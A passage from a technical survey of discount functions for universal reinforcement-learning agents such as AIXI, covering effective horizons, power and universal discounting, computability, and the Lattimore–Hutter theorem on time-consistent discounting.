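Since the staircase has no best policy, the agent could accept one that comes within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the supremum. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it can stop at step 99, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at step 999. This works, but someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, and that choice sets the earliest acceptable stopping time, just as the choice of a lifetime set the latest. The agent must also choose its plan once and keep it. If it only checks at each step that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum is still available, it can wait forever, because one always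 will be. The tolerance has no clear meaning for the worker, whose supremum is infinite.

Another approach is to use geometric discounting and let $\gamma$ approach 1. At every $\gamma < 1$ the agent stops on the staircase, but raising $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.999999 moves the stop from step 31 to step 999. The stopping time grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the limiting policy again waits forever. Hutter concludes that one must either fix $\gamma < 1$ in advance, without a principle for choosing it, or use finer criteria that include higher-order terms. Researchers have studied the limit $\gamma \to 1$ in depth, but typically for environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

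### Environments with a bounded total reward

Shane Legg and Hutter changed the environments instead of the agent. Their measure of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* needed a single definition, and a free discount parameter would have given a different measure for each of its values. They observe that discounting does two jobs: it keeps the sum of rewards finite, and it sets how much early rewards count relative to late ones. They get both by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then its plain expected total,

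$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\right] \leq 1$$

and the environment itself determines how reward is spread over time.

The worker's world violates this condition because its total reward is unbounded. Meeting the condition would require shrinking the rewards for later holidays until the total is at most 1, which amounts to choosing a discount function and building it into the environment.

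*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier account of the same measure, defends the condition that total reward be bounded. The condition seems natural for an artificial game such as chess, but stranger for a whole universe. The paper argues that a universe does not contain rewards for particular agents; reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, so the bound can belong to the agent's goal system. This reasonably answers the worry about physics, but the designer of the goal system must then decide how to ration the reward.

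The condition is also hard to apply. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the measure into a runnable test, notes that there is no practical way to know whether a given program respects the bound. Geometric discounting would avoid this problem, but it gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has probably learnt the most. The test therefore uses undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length, which brings back the fixed lifetime.

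More fundamentally, a bounded total does not guarantee an optimal policy. The staircase gives at most one reward, which is always below 1, so it satisfies the condition without modification. Yet no policy attains its supremum. This matters little for the intelligence measure, which only has to assign a value to each policy, but it matters more for an agent such as AIXI, whose definition requires a maximum.

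### Hutter's conjecture

Hutter noted that the worker's environment is highly "nonlocal in time", since the value of today's work depends on holidays that may be very far ahead. He still conjectured that the infinite limit makes AIXI behave correctly in weakly separable environments. In April 2000 he added that he supposed the best actions would converge in these environments as $m$ grows. In December he wrote that the limit of these actions "may exist", and the 2003 statement leaves this point out.

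The conjecture is hard to test because weak separability has no exact definition. Hutter says he uses the term qualitatively for a group of more general conditions, including "farsighted" and "asymptotically learnable". An environment is farsighted if the best action at each step converges as $m$ goes to infinity. The worker's environment is farsighted because, once the lifetime is long enough, the best action on any given day is always to work. Hutter described the example as not farsighted in 2000, but in 2003 he presented it as a farsighted environment in which the limit makes no sense. Farsightedness alone is therefore not enough for the conjecture to hold.

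Asymptotic learnability doesn't obviously help either. It requires the proportion of steps on which AIXI and AIμ act differently to go to zero. If AIXI learns to copy AIμ in the worker's environment, as Hutter expects, the two agents agree on almost every step and both earn nothing. A correct version of the conjecture would need a condition that limits how far ahead the consequences of an action can matter. Independent episodes provide such a condition, because AIμ's choice stops depending on the horizon once the horizon is long enough. Hutter argued only informally that the limit "might also be safe" for AIXI in these environments after enough experience, and they are a much narrower class than the conjecture covers.

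*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* says that one can let $m$ go to infinity in certain special classes, but that the universal mixture belongs to none of them. The analysis of AIXI in these classes was still an open problem when the paper appeared in 2009. Hutter nevertheless expects AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including the horizon, and he ranks this problem last of 28 by importance or interest. But in his own example, a worker with a lifetime of 110 days and one with a lifetime of 10,100 days act differently on every day from day 11 to day 100, which makes that expectation hard to accept in full generality.

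No one appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture since. Later work has mostly avoided the limit by assuming a finite lifetime or a discount function with a finite sum. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which introduces a universal agent that predicts its returns directly instead of modelling the environment, still uses geometric discounting.

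## Discount functions and the effective horizon

A discount function with a finite sum lets an agent give weight to every future step while keeping its total reward finite. This removes the need to choose a last step, but someone still has to choose how fast the weights fall, and that rate determines how far ahead the agent plans in practice.

### Tail sums and normalised value

A date-based discount function gives each step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$. The weight belongs to the step itself, so a reward at step 50 has weight $\gamma_{50}$ whether the agent is deciding at step 1 or at step 49. The tail sum $\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \cdots$ is all the weight that remains at step $k$. As before, the agent maximises the expected value of

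$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t$$

This is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ does not affect which policy is best, because $\Gamma_k$ is the same for every policy. But without the division, values would shrink to zero as the agent aged, whatever it did.

Separating the present reward from the rest gives

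$$V_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\, r_k + \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_k}\, V_{k+1}$$

The two fractions are the shares of the remaining weight that fall on the present reward and on all later rewards, so they add up to 1.

### Two measures of foresight

In his 2006 paper, Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps it takes for the tail sum to halve:

$$h_k^{\text{eff}} = \min\{h \geq 0 : \Gamma_{k+h} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\Gamma_k\}$$

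For example, suppose an agent earns 1/2 at every step. At step $k$, and only then, it can enrol on a course that lasts $n$ steps. It would earn nothing during the course and 1 at every step afterwards. Refusing has a normalised value of 1/2. Enrolling has a normalised value of $\Gamma_{k+n}/\Gamma_k$, the share of the weight that lies after the course. The agent therefore strictly prefers to enrol exactly when the course is shorter than its effective horizon.

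The choice of one half is a convention. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the user choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and defines $H_t(\varepsilon)$ as the smallest $h$ with $\Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon$. In the example, $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the cut-off for an agent that earns $\varepsilon$ per step instead of 1/2. A small $\varepsilon$ is useful for planning because ignoring everything after $H_t(\varepsilon)$ steps changes the normalised value by at most $\varepsilon$.

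Hutter also uses the quasi-horizon, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if each step used as much as the present one. Its reciprocal is the share of the remaining weight on the present reward.

Hutter's table compares five kinds of discounting. In the version below, the exponent of the power weights is written as $\alpha > 1$, and ≈ marks approximations for large $k$.

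| Discounting | $\gamma_t$ | $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | $\frac{1}{2}(m-k+1)$ | $m-k+1$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Power | $t^{-\alpha}$ | ≈ $k^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$ | ≈ $(2^{1/(\alpha-1)}-1)\,k$ | ≈ $k/(\alpha-1)$ |
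| Near-harmonic | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | ≈ $1/\ln k$ | ≈ $k^2$ | ≈ $k\ln k$ |

For geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.95$, the tail is a geometric series:

$$\Gamma_k = \gamma^k(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \frac{\Gamma_{k+h}}{\Gamma_k} = \gamma^h$$

The age $k$ cancels. Setting $0.95^h = 1/2$ gives $h = \ln 2/\ln(1/0.95) \approx 0.693/0.0513 \approx 13.5$, which rounds up to 14 whole steps. The agent would accept a course of 13 steps but not one of 14, whether it is at step 1 or step 1,000,000.

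For quadratic weights, each term splits into a difference:

$$\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)} = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{t+1}$$

The discount $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ equals $1/t - 1/(t+1)$, so summing the terms from $t = k$ on cancels everything except $1/k$, and $\Gamma_k = 1/k$. The tail has halved when $1/(k+h) = 1/(2k)$, so the effective horizon is $h = k$. At step 5 this agent's horizon is 5, shorter than the geometric agent's, but at step 1,000 it is 1,000.

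The gap widens as the tolerance shrinks. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the geometric agent's horizon is 90 steps, whereas the quadratic agent's is $99k$, because $k/(k+h)$ falls to 1/100 when $h = 99k$.

The two measures usually have similar sizes, but they come apart for near-harmonic weights. The tail $1/\ln k$ halves only when the logarithm doubles, at about step $k^2$. An agent aged 100 therefore has about half its remaining weight beyond step 10,000, although its quasi-horizon is only about 460. (These weights have to start at $t = 2$, because $\ln 1 = 0$.)

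Leike adds an intermediate case, $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, whose horizon grows with the square root of the agent's age. The tail sum is about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, which gives $H_t(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt{t}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$. Leike's thesis omits the factor 2 in the first term. At step 10,000, the horizon for $\varepsilon = 1/2$ is about 139 steps.

Papers also differ on the effective horizon under geometric discounting. *Universal Intelligence* calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the "effective horizon", which is 20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$ and is Hutter's quasi-horizon. Hutter gives the effective horizon as roughly $\ln(1/\gamma)$ in his short paper of December 2000 and again in the introduction to the 2006 paper. That can't be right, since it would shrink to zero as the agent became more patient, but the formula in his table is correct.

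### The time scale hidden in a geometric rate

The rate $\gamma$ in geometric discounting sets a time scale, so in 2006 Hutter called the apparent removal of the arbitrary last step "an illusion". An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a reward 100 steps away less than 0.6% of the weight of a reward now. It would turn down a 100-step course that multiplied its income by a hundred, even after a million steps of experience.

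This may be acceptable when the designer knows the task. For example, if each step carries a known risk that the agent's life will end, the designer can use that risk to set $\gamma$. But AIXI has to act in every computable environment, so no single task can determine its discount rate.

The rate also depends on the length of a step. If the designer shortens the step from a day to an hour and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.95, the effective horizon drops from 13.5 days to 13.5 hours. To keep the same preferences, the designer would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.998.

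Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 lengthens the effective horizon but leaves it just as arbitrary. The horizon is about 693 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$ and about 693,000 at $\gamma = 0.999999$. For any particular course, a high enough $\gamma$ will make the agent enrol, but the designer has to fix $\gamma$ before knowing how long the courses are. Taking the limit $\gamma \to 1$ avoids this choice but brings back the problem of the lazy immortal agent.

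Hutter points out that the agent also cannot use a higher $\gamma$ at each decision step $k$ without becoming inconsistent. If it uses 0.9 today and 0.99 tomorrow, it may abandon its plan, as an agent with a moving horizon does.

### Foresight in proportion to age

Power weights achieve a similar effect without this problem. Under quadratic discounting, the weight of step $t+1$ relative to step $t$ is

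$$\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t} = \frac{t(t+1)}{(t+1)(t+2)} = \frac{t}{t+2}$$

This ratio is 1/3 at $t = 1$, 0.95 at $t = 38$ and 0.999 at $t = 1998$. Around any date, the agent behaves roughly like a geometric discounter, with a rate that rises towards 1 as the date gets later. The rate depends on the date of the reward, not the date of the decision, so the agent can become more patient without revising its plans.

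Power weights also have no built-in unit of time. The weight of step $2t$ relative to step $t$ is $2^{-\alpha}$ for every $t$, so the relative weight of two steps depends only on the ratio of their times. If the designer measures steps in hours instead of days, a quadratic discounter that has run for a year still has an effective horizon of about a year. Hutter therefore recommends quadratic discounting in the 2006 paper, and *Universal Intelligence* calls it a more promising candidate than geometric discounting for an agent meant to handle every task.

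The designer still has to choose the exponent, and the horizon is very sensitive to it:

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Effective horizon at a large age $k$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | $0.41k$ |
| 2 | $k$ |
| 1.5 | $3k$ |
| 1.1 | $1023k$ |

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says that the ratio of horizon to age should be of order 1, because any other number would need its own justification. This convention is reasonable, but it does not give a reason to choose $\alpha = 2$ over $\alpha = 1.5$.

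Another hidden choice is when to start counting the agent's steps, because power weights depend on that count. If an operator restarts the clock of an agent that has run for 10,000 steps but leaves its memory intact, the agent's effective horizon drops from 10,000 steps to 1. The restart would not affect a geometric discounter.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* confirmed in a running program that the growing horizon under power discounting influenced when the agent chose to collect distant rewards.

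Growing effective horizons can complicate proofs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its theorems from geometric discounting to other date-based weights, but only to those that fall faster than a geometric sequence. For these weights, a single upper bound on the effective horizon holds at every step. Power weights have no such bound, so the extension does not cover them.

### The impatience of a young agent

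An agent whose foresight matches its age can't look far ahead at the start. Under quadratic discounting, the first reward has weight $1/2$ and all later rewards together have weight $\Gamma_2 = 1/2$. At step 1 the agent would therefore prefer a reward of 1 now, followed by nothing, to no reward now and 0.99 at every later step.

The staircase, where stopping at step $n$ pays $n/(n+1)$ once, shows the same impatience. For a quadratic discounter, stopping at step $n$ is worth

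$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n(n+1)} = \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}$$

before normalisation. This is 1/4 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2 and 1/16 at step 3, so the agent stops at once and takes 1/2. A geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.95$ waits until step 4 and collects 4/5.

The quadratic discounter does badly here only because it meets the staircase early. If the staircase first appears at step 1,000, with the first stair still worth 1/2, the agent waits for the 22nd stair and receives 22/23. But many environments contain irreversible choices, and an agent that makes one at step 1 will not benefit from the patience it would have had later.

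Near-harmonic weights hardly help, although they give much longer horizons at large $t$. Starting from $t = 2$, about half of the total weight still falls on the first reward.

A designer could instead give the agent an artificial starting age $c$. The weights $1/((t+c)(t+c+1))$ have tail sum $1/(k+c)$ and effective horizon $k + c$. With $c = 1000$, the agent looks about 1,000 steps ahead from the beginning. However, $c$ is a time scale chosen in advance, which power weights were supposed to avoid, so a designer using these quadratic weights has to accept either a short horizon early on or an arbitrary constant.

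### Universal discounting

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter goes beyond power weights and prefers the universal discount

$$\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$$

where $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number $t$, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The definition of $K$ allows only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. A program of length $\ell$ claims the fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all infinite bit strings, namely those that begin with it, and the claims of different programs never overlap.

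The universal weight of time $t$ is at most $1/t$ for most $t$, because most numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. It is always at least some constant times $1/(t\log^2 t)$, because a program can always list the digits of $t$ and specify their number. Universal weights therefore resemble near-harmonic ones for most $t$.

They differ at dates that are large but easy to describe. A typical date close to $2^{1000}$ has a weight of around $2^{-1000}$ or less, but $2^{1000}$ has a far larger weight because a short program can compute it from the exponent. The weights therefore do not fall steadily, and the agent can prefer a reward on a distant but easily described date to the same reward on an ordinary date much sooner. This is hard to defend as a way to value time. Hutter's theorems in the 2006 paper assume that weights never increase, so they do not apply to this discount.

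These simple distant dates are also what gives the agent its long horizon. A program that prints $t$ becomes a program that prints $2^t$ with the addition of a fixed number of bits, say $c$. The weight of step $2^t$ is therefore at least $2^{-c}$ times the weight of step $t$. Adding this up over all $t \geq k$ gives

$$\Gamma_{2^k} \geq 2^{-c}\,\Gamma_k$$

At every age $k$, at least the fixed fraction $2^{-c}$ of the remaining weight lies at or beyond step $2^k$. Under quadratic discounting that fraction is $k/2^k$, which is below $10^{-28}$ at $k = 100$. The same argument works for any strictly increasing computable function in place of $2^k$, although $c$ may depend on the function.

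Hutter says that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A result about slowly converging sums in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) helps to show why. Each number has a weight, which is at least $2^{-n}$ if the number has a program of at most $n$ bits. Andreev states that the smallest number $N$ after which the weights sum to less than $2^{-n}$ outgrows every computable function of $n$. $N$ must be at least as large as the largest number with a program of at most $n$ bits. If a computable function $g(n)$ were always at least that large, a short program could print $g(n) + 1$ from a description of $n$, which takes far fewer than $n$ bits when $n$ is large. Then $g(n) + 1$ would itself have a program of at most $n$ bits, which contradicts the assumption that $g(n)$ is at least as large as every such number.

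Suppose that some computable function $f(k)$ were at least as large as the effective horizon at every age $k$. The tail would then at least halve between step $k$ and step $k + f(k)$. Starting at step 1 and repeating this jump $n + 1$ times would lead to a step, computable from $n$, after which the tail was less than $2^{-n}$. By Andreev's result, no computable function gives such a step for every $n$. The effective horizon must therefore exceed any given computable function at some age, and in fact at infinitely many.

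*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) notes that the universal discount $2^{-K(t)}$ also has a tail at least as heavy, up to a constant factor, as that of any convergent computable series. This bound covers geometric, power and near-harmonic weights.

Hutter prefers the universal discount because it can reproduce the effect of any computable discount function with a finite sum. For any such function $\gamma_t$, some constant $c > 0$ makes $c\gamma_t \leq 2^{-K(t)}$ at every step. Under universal discounting, a reward between 0 and 1 at step $t$ contributes between 0 and $2^{-K(t)}$ to the total. Scaling the rewards down so that they contribute only between 0 and $c\gamma_t$ makes the agent behave as though it used $\gamma_t$, because the constant $c$ does not affect its choices.

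Imitation in the other direction quickly becomes impossible. A geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.95$ would value a reward at step 1,000 as much as one at step 1 only if the later reward were multiplied by about $10^{22}$, which would put it far outside the permitted range.

If the agent multiplies each reward by $2^{-K(t)}$, however, whoever sets the rewards needs to know $K(t)$ to cancel that factor exactly, and no program can compute $K(t)$ for every $t$. The imitation is straightforward only if the environment supplies rewards already between 0 and $2^{-K(t)}$ and the agent adds them up unchanged. The designer of the environment then decides how to spread reward over time, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

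The universal discount still involves an arbitrary choice, since $K$ depends on the computer that runs the programs. The definition permits unnatural universal computers, such as one on which the one-bit program 0 prints 1,000,000 and every other program starts with 1. An agent using that computer would place at least half of its total weight on step 1,000,000.

### What incomputable weights cost

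Most discount functions in use are computable. Leike's thesis assumes computability throughout so that discounted reward sums are computable too, which rules out the universal discount $2^{-K(t)}$. *On the Computability of AIXI* requires only that a program can approximate the weights from below. The universal discount meets this weaker condition because a program can search for shorter descriptions of $t$ and raise its estimate of the weight each time it finds one. The discount is still not computable, because the program cannot tell in general whether an even shorter description exists.

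The loss is clearest for AIμ. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can find a policy within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if the environment is computable and never ends, and the discount function is computable. The program finds the date after which less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight remains, and ignores everything later. With the universal discount, a program cannot find this date in general. Andreev notes that doing so requires an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

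Leike and Hutter prove a weaker guarantee, that the optimal expected value is limit-computable for any discount function that a program can approximate from below. This means a program can produce estimates that converge to the correct value, though it may never be able to compute how close they are. Some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is therefore also limit-computable.

The universal discount makes AIXI only a little harder to compute. AIXI is already incomputable because of its prior, and Leike and Hutter classify its $\varepsilon$-optimal version as limit computable whether it has a fixed lifetime or a discount of this general kind. This holds if the agent counts rewards received before an environment ends, as it does under their preferred definition of value. Giving up computable weights is a bigger problem for a designer who wants a program that runs, even in a fully known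 environment.

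## Time consistency and which discount functions have it

Some discount functions lead an agent to abandon its plans even though it has learnt nothing new. The best-known example is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $n$ steps away the weight $1/(1+\kappa n)$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the agent more impatient.

Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and each step is a day. The agent can have a reward of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, and it doesn't have to commit until Tuesday.

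| Day of decision | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it takes the 16, which by Monday's weights is the worse choice.

The reversal happens because hyperbolic weights fall steeply at short delays and gently at long ones. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that with $\kappa = 1$, one extra step of delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but reduces the weight of a reward nine steps away by only an eleventh. Wednesday's weight is therefore 2/3 of Tuesday's on Monday, but only 1/2 of it on Tuesday, so any Tuesday reward between 15 and 20 produces the same change of mind.

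Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the same numbers in an example where inconsistency leaves the agent worse off. Buying a gym membership gives a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later gives $-16$, and the benefits one step after that give $30$. At the start the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so the agent goes home and never uses the membership.

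Much of the interest in hyperbolic discounting comes from reversals of this kind. According to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), laboratory studies have documented many departures from a constant discount rate, including preferences that reverse as rewards draw near.

### The discount matrix

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote the value of a stream of rewards at step $k$ as

$$V_k = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d_{t-k}\, r_t$$

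Economists usually treat this as the founding formula of discounted utility, although *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* points out that Samuelson's paper was mainly about how to measure utility. Because the weight depends only on the delay $t-k$, the formula covers hyperbolic discounting and moving horizons, but not power weights or a fixed lifetime.

Lattimore and Hutter let the weight $d_t^k$ depend on both the step $t$ of the reward and the step $k$ of the decision. They collect these weights in a discount matrix, whose column $k$, the discount vector $d^k$, holds the weights that the agent uses when it decides at step $k$. The entries can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the agent may become more or less patient as it ages.

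The table shows the start of the matrix for hyperbolic discounting with $\kappa = 1$, and for the quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$.

| Step of the reward | Hyperbolic, deciding at step 1 | Hyperbolic, deciding at step 2 | Hyperbolic, deciding at step 3 | Quadratic, deciding at any of these steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/20 |

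The blank cells are for rewards that lie in the past, whose weights make no difference to any decision.

A discount matrix is time-consistent if agents with the weights $d^j$ and $d^k$ have the same optimal policies for the future. This must hold for all steps $j$ and $k$, in every environment, and after every history that reaches both steps. As with a fixed lifetime, a plan that is optimal under $d^1$ remains optimal under $d^1$ after any history it can lead to. If $d^k$ makes the same policies optimal, the agent has no reason to depart from the plan at step $k$.

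In the 2011 version of the paper, Lattimore and Hutter compared single policies, using an arbitrary rule to pick one when several were optimal. In the later version, *General Time Consistent Discounting*, they compare the whole sets of optimal policies.

The difference matters for a moving horizon with $H = 1$. At step 1 this agent gives no weight to step 2, so it regards every action at step 2 as equally good. At step 2 only the actions with the highest immediate reward are optimal. Because these sets differ, the matrix is inconsistent under the later definition, even though the agent never reverses a preference. Comparing single policies could miss this if the tie-breaking rule happened to pick the action with the highest reward.

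### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k > 0$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \qquad \text{for all } t \geq k$$

For an agent to be time consistent, its weights at step $k$ must be its original weights multiplied by a single positive number, which may vary with $k$. The relative sizes of the weights therefore stay the same as the agent ages.

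One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the equation holds, and take any history that ends before step $t \geq k$. The value of a policy $\pi$ from there on is

$$V^{\pi}_{d^k} = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} d_i^k\, \mathbf{E}^{\pi}[r_i] = \alpha_k \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} d_i^1\, \mathbf{E}^{\pi}[r_i] = \alpha_k V^{\pi}_{d^1}$$

Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so $d^k$ and $d^1$ make the same policies optimal.

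For the other direction, suppose the matrix is time-consistent. The proof uses environments where the agent makes only one choice, at step $k$, between two rewards that arrive at different times.

1. Suppose that for some $t \geq k$ one of $d_t^1$ and $d_t^k$ is zero and the other is positive. Offer the agent a choice between a reward of 1 at step $t$ and no reward at all. Under the vector with the zero, both options are optimal. Under the other vector, only taking the reward is. This contradicts consistency, so the two vectors must have their zeros in the same places.
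2. Suppose now that the vectors have the same zeros but are not proportional from step $k$ on. Then there are two steps $t_1 < t_2$, with positive weights, for which the ratios $d_{t_2}^1/d_{t_1}^1$ and $d_{t_2}^k/d_{t_1}^k$ differ. Let $r$ be the midpoint between these ratios, and offer a choice between $r$ at step $t_1$ and 1 at step $t_2$.
3. An agent prefers the early reward if $r\,d_{t_1} > d_{t_2}$, which means that its ratio is below $r$. One of the two ratios is below $r$ and the other is above it. One vector therefore makes the early reward optimal and the other makes the late reward optimal, which again contradicts consistency.

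If $r$ is greater than 1, dividing both rewards by $r$ brings them back into the permitted range without affecting the choice. (The last line of the published proof assigns the two preferences to the wrong vectors, but the argument still works.)

The Monday–Tuesday example is a case of step 3. The ratio is 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday, and $16/30 \approx 0.53$ lies between them. The proof shows that the same construction works for any discount matrix whose relative weights change, so every inconsistent matrix has some simple environment in which the agent can depart from its earlier plan. This need not happen in every environment, and chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom have this problem.

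Weights can look different but be equivalent, because they may differ only by the factor $\alpha_k$. For example, geometric discounting may use the weight $\gamma^t$, which depends on the date, or $\gamma^{t-k}$, which depends on the delay. These differ only by the factor $\gamma^{-k}$, which is the same for all rewards.

### Strotz's result and weights attached to dates

The theorem extends a much older result. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and reconsiders the plan at every moment. Time is continuous, and the weight $\lambda(t-\tau)$ on a date $t$ depends on its distance from the present $\tau$. The best plan equalises the discounted marginal utility of consumption (the value of one more unit) across all dates, so marginal utility must rise at the same rate as the weight falls.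 When the consumer replans later, the original path is still best only if the weight on each date falls at the same rate as before, even though the date is now closer. The rate must therefore be the same at every distance, which makes the discount function geometric, a case Strotz called the "harmony case".

In discrete time the result follows from the theorem in a few lines. Let $d_t^k = f(t-k)$, with $f(0) = 1$. Consistency between steps 1 and 2 requires

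$$f(t-2) = \alpha_2\, f(t-1) \qquad \text{for all } t \geq 2$$

Setting $n = t-2$ and $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$ gives $f(n+1) = \gamma f(n)$, so $f(n) = \gamma^n$. Among delay-based discount functions, only the geometric ones are therefore time-consistent, including $\gamma = 1$, which gives no discounting. Skalse and Abate also include $\gamma = 0$ in their statement of the result, but it should be excluded. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent cares only about the present reward, which is the moving horizon with $H = 1$ again, and that isn't time-consistent under their definition either.

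Power weights such as $t^{-2}$ are time-consistent even though they are not geometric. They depend on the date rather than the delay, so every column of the matrix is the same and $\alpha_k = 1$ for every $k$.

Strotz illustrated this distinction with the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. The pleasure may get its weight from how far away the date is, or from its being the drinker's birthday. Only the first weight changes as the date approaches. Strotz's formula puts any effect of the calendar date into the utility function and leaves only the effect of distance in $\lambda$. Power weights are then part of the utility function and $\lambda$ is constant, so these weights belong to the harmony case.

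Later papers sometimes leave this condition out. For example, *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) says Strotz showed that geometric discounting with a constant factor is the only time-consistent discount function. This is true when the weights depend only on delay, but not for discount functions in general.

The same discount curve can be time-consistent or inconsistent, depending on whether it restarts at each decision. If the hyperbolic weights are attached to dates, counting from Monday, then Tuesday always has weight 1/2 and Wednesday always has weight 1/3. On Tuesday the agent still compares 8 with 10 and waits for the 30 as planned.

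Moghimi and colleagues tested this idea in trained systems. An earlier method for hyperbolic discounting, which Fedus and colleagues published in 2019, learned a policy that depended only on the current state of a game. But when hyperbolic weights start at the beginning of an episode, the best action also depends on how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues' method takes elapsed time into account, and it outperformed the earlier method on Atari games. Its policy is time-consistent because the weights stay fixed to the steps of the episode. An agent that restarted the curve at every step would have the Monday–Tuesday problem however well it was trained.

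### Consistency, stationarity and time invariance

Economists have often confused time consistency with two other properties. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes the three by what can change without affecting the agent's choice between two dated rewards.

- **Stationarity:** the choice stays the same if both rewards move later by the same amount, while the decision date stays put.
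- **Time invariance:** the choice stays the same if the rewards and the decision date all move later by the same amount.
- **Time consistency:** the choice stays the same if only the decision date moves.

Any two of these properties imply the third, because moving the rewards and the decision date together has the same effect as moving the rewards and then the decision date. If two of the three moves never affect the agent's choice, the third can't either.

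For an agent that maximises a weighted sum of rewards, stationarity means that each discount vector is geometric. Time invariance means that the weights depend only on the delay before a reward, and time consistency means that they depend only on the date of the reward. In both cases, the weights used at each decision step may also be scaled by a positive factor specific to that step. The candidate discount functions compare as follows.

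| Discounting | Weight $d_t^k$ for $t \geq k$ | Time-consistent | Time-invariant | Stationary | Finite sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t \leq m$, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 if $t < k+H$, otherwise 0 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horizon proportional to age | 1 if $t < k+\beta k$, otherwise 0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$, with $0 < \gamma < 1$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
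| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Power | $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| None | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Geometric discounting is the only entry with all four properties. A consistent agent can still behave badly. For example, the undiscounted agent on the staircase waits forever, even though its preferences never change.

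An agent can also be stationary without being time-invariant or time-consistent. In an example from Gan and colleagues, the agent discounts geometrically at every step but changes its factor as it ages. It chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and one of 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth $0.95 \times 110 = 104.5$ at step 3, so the agent plans to wait for it. One step later, its factor has dropped to 0.75 and the later reward is worth only 82.5 at step 3, so the agent now prefers the 100.

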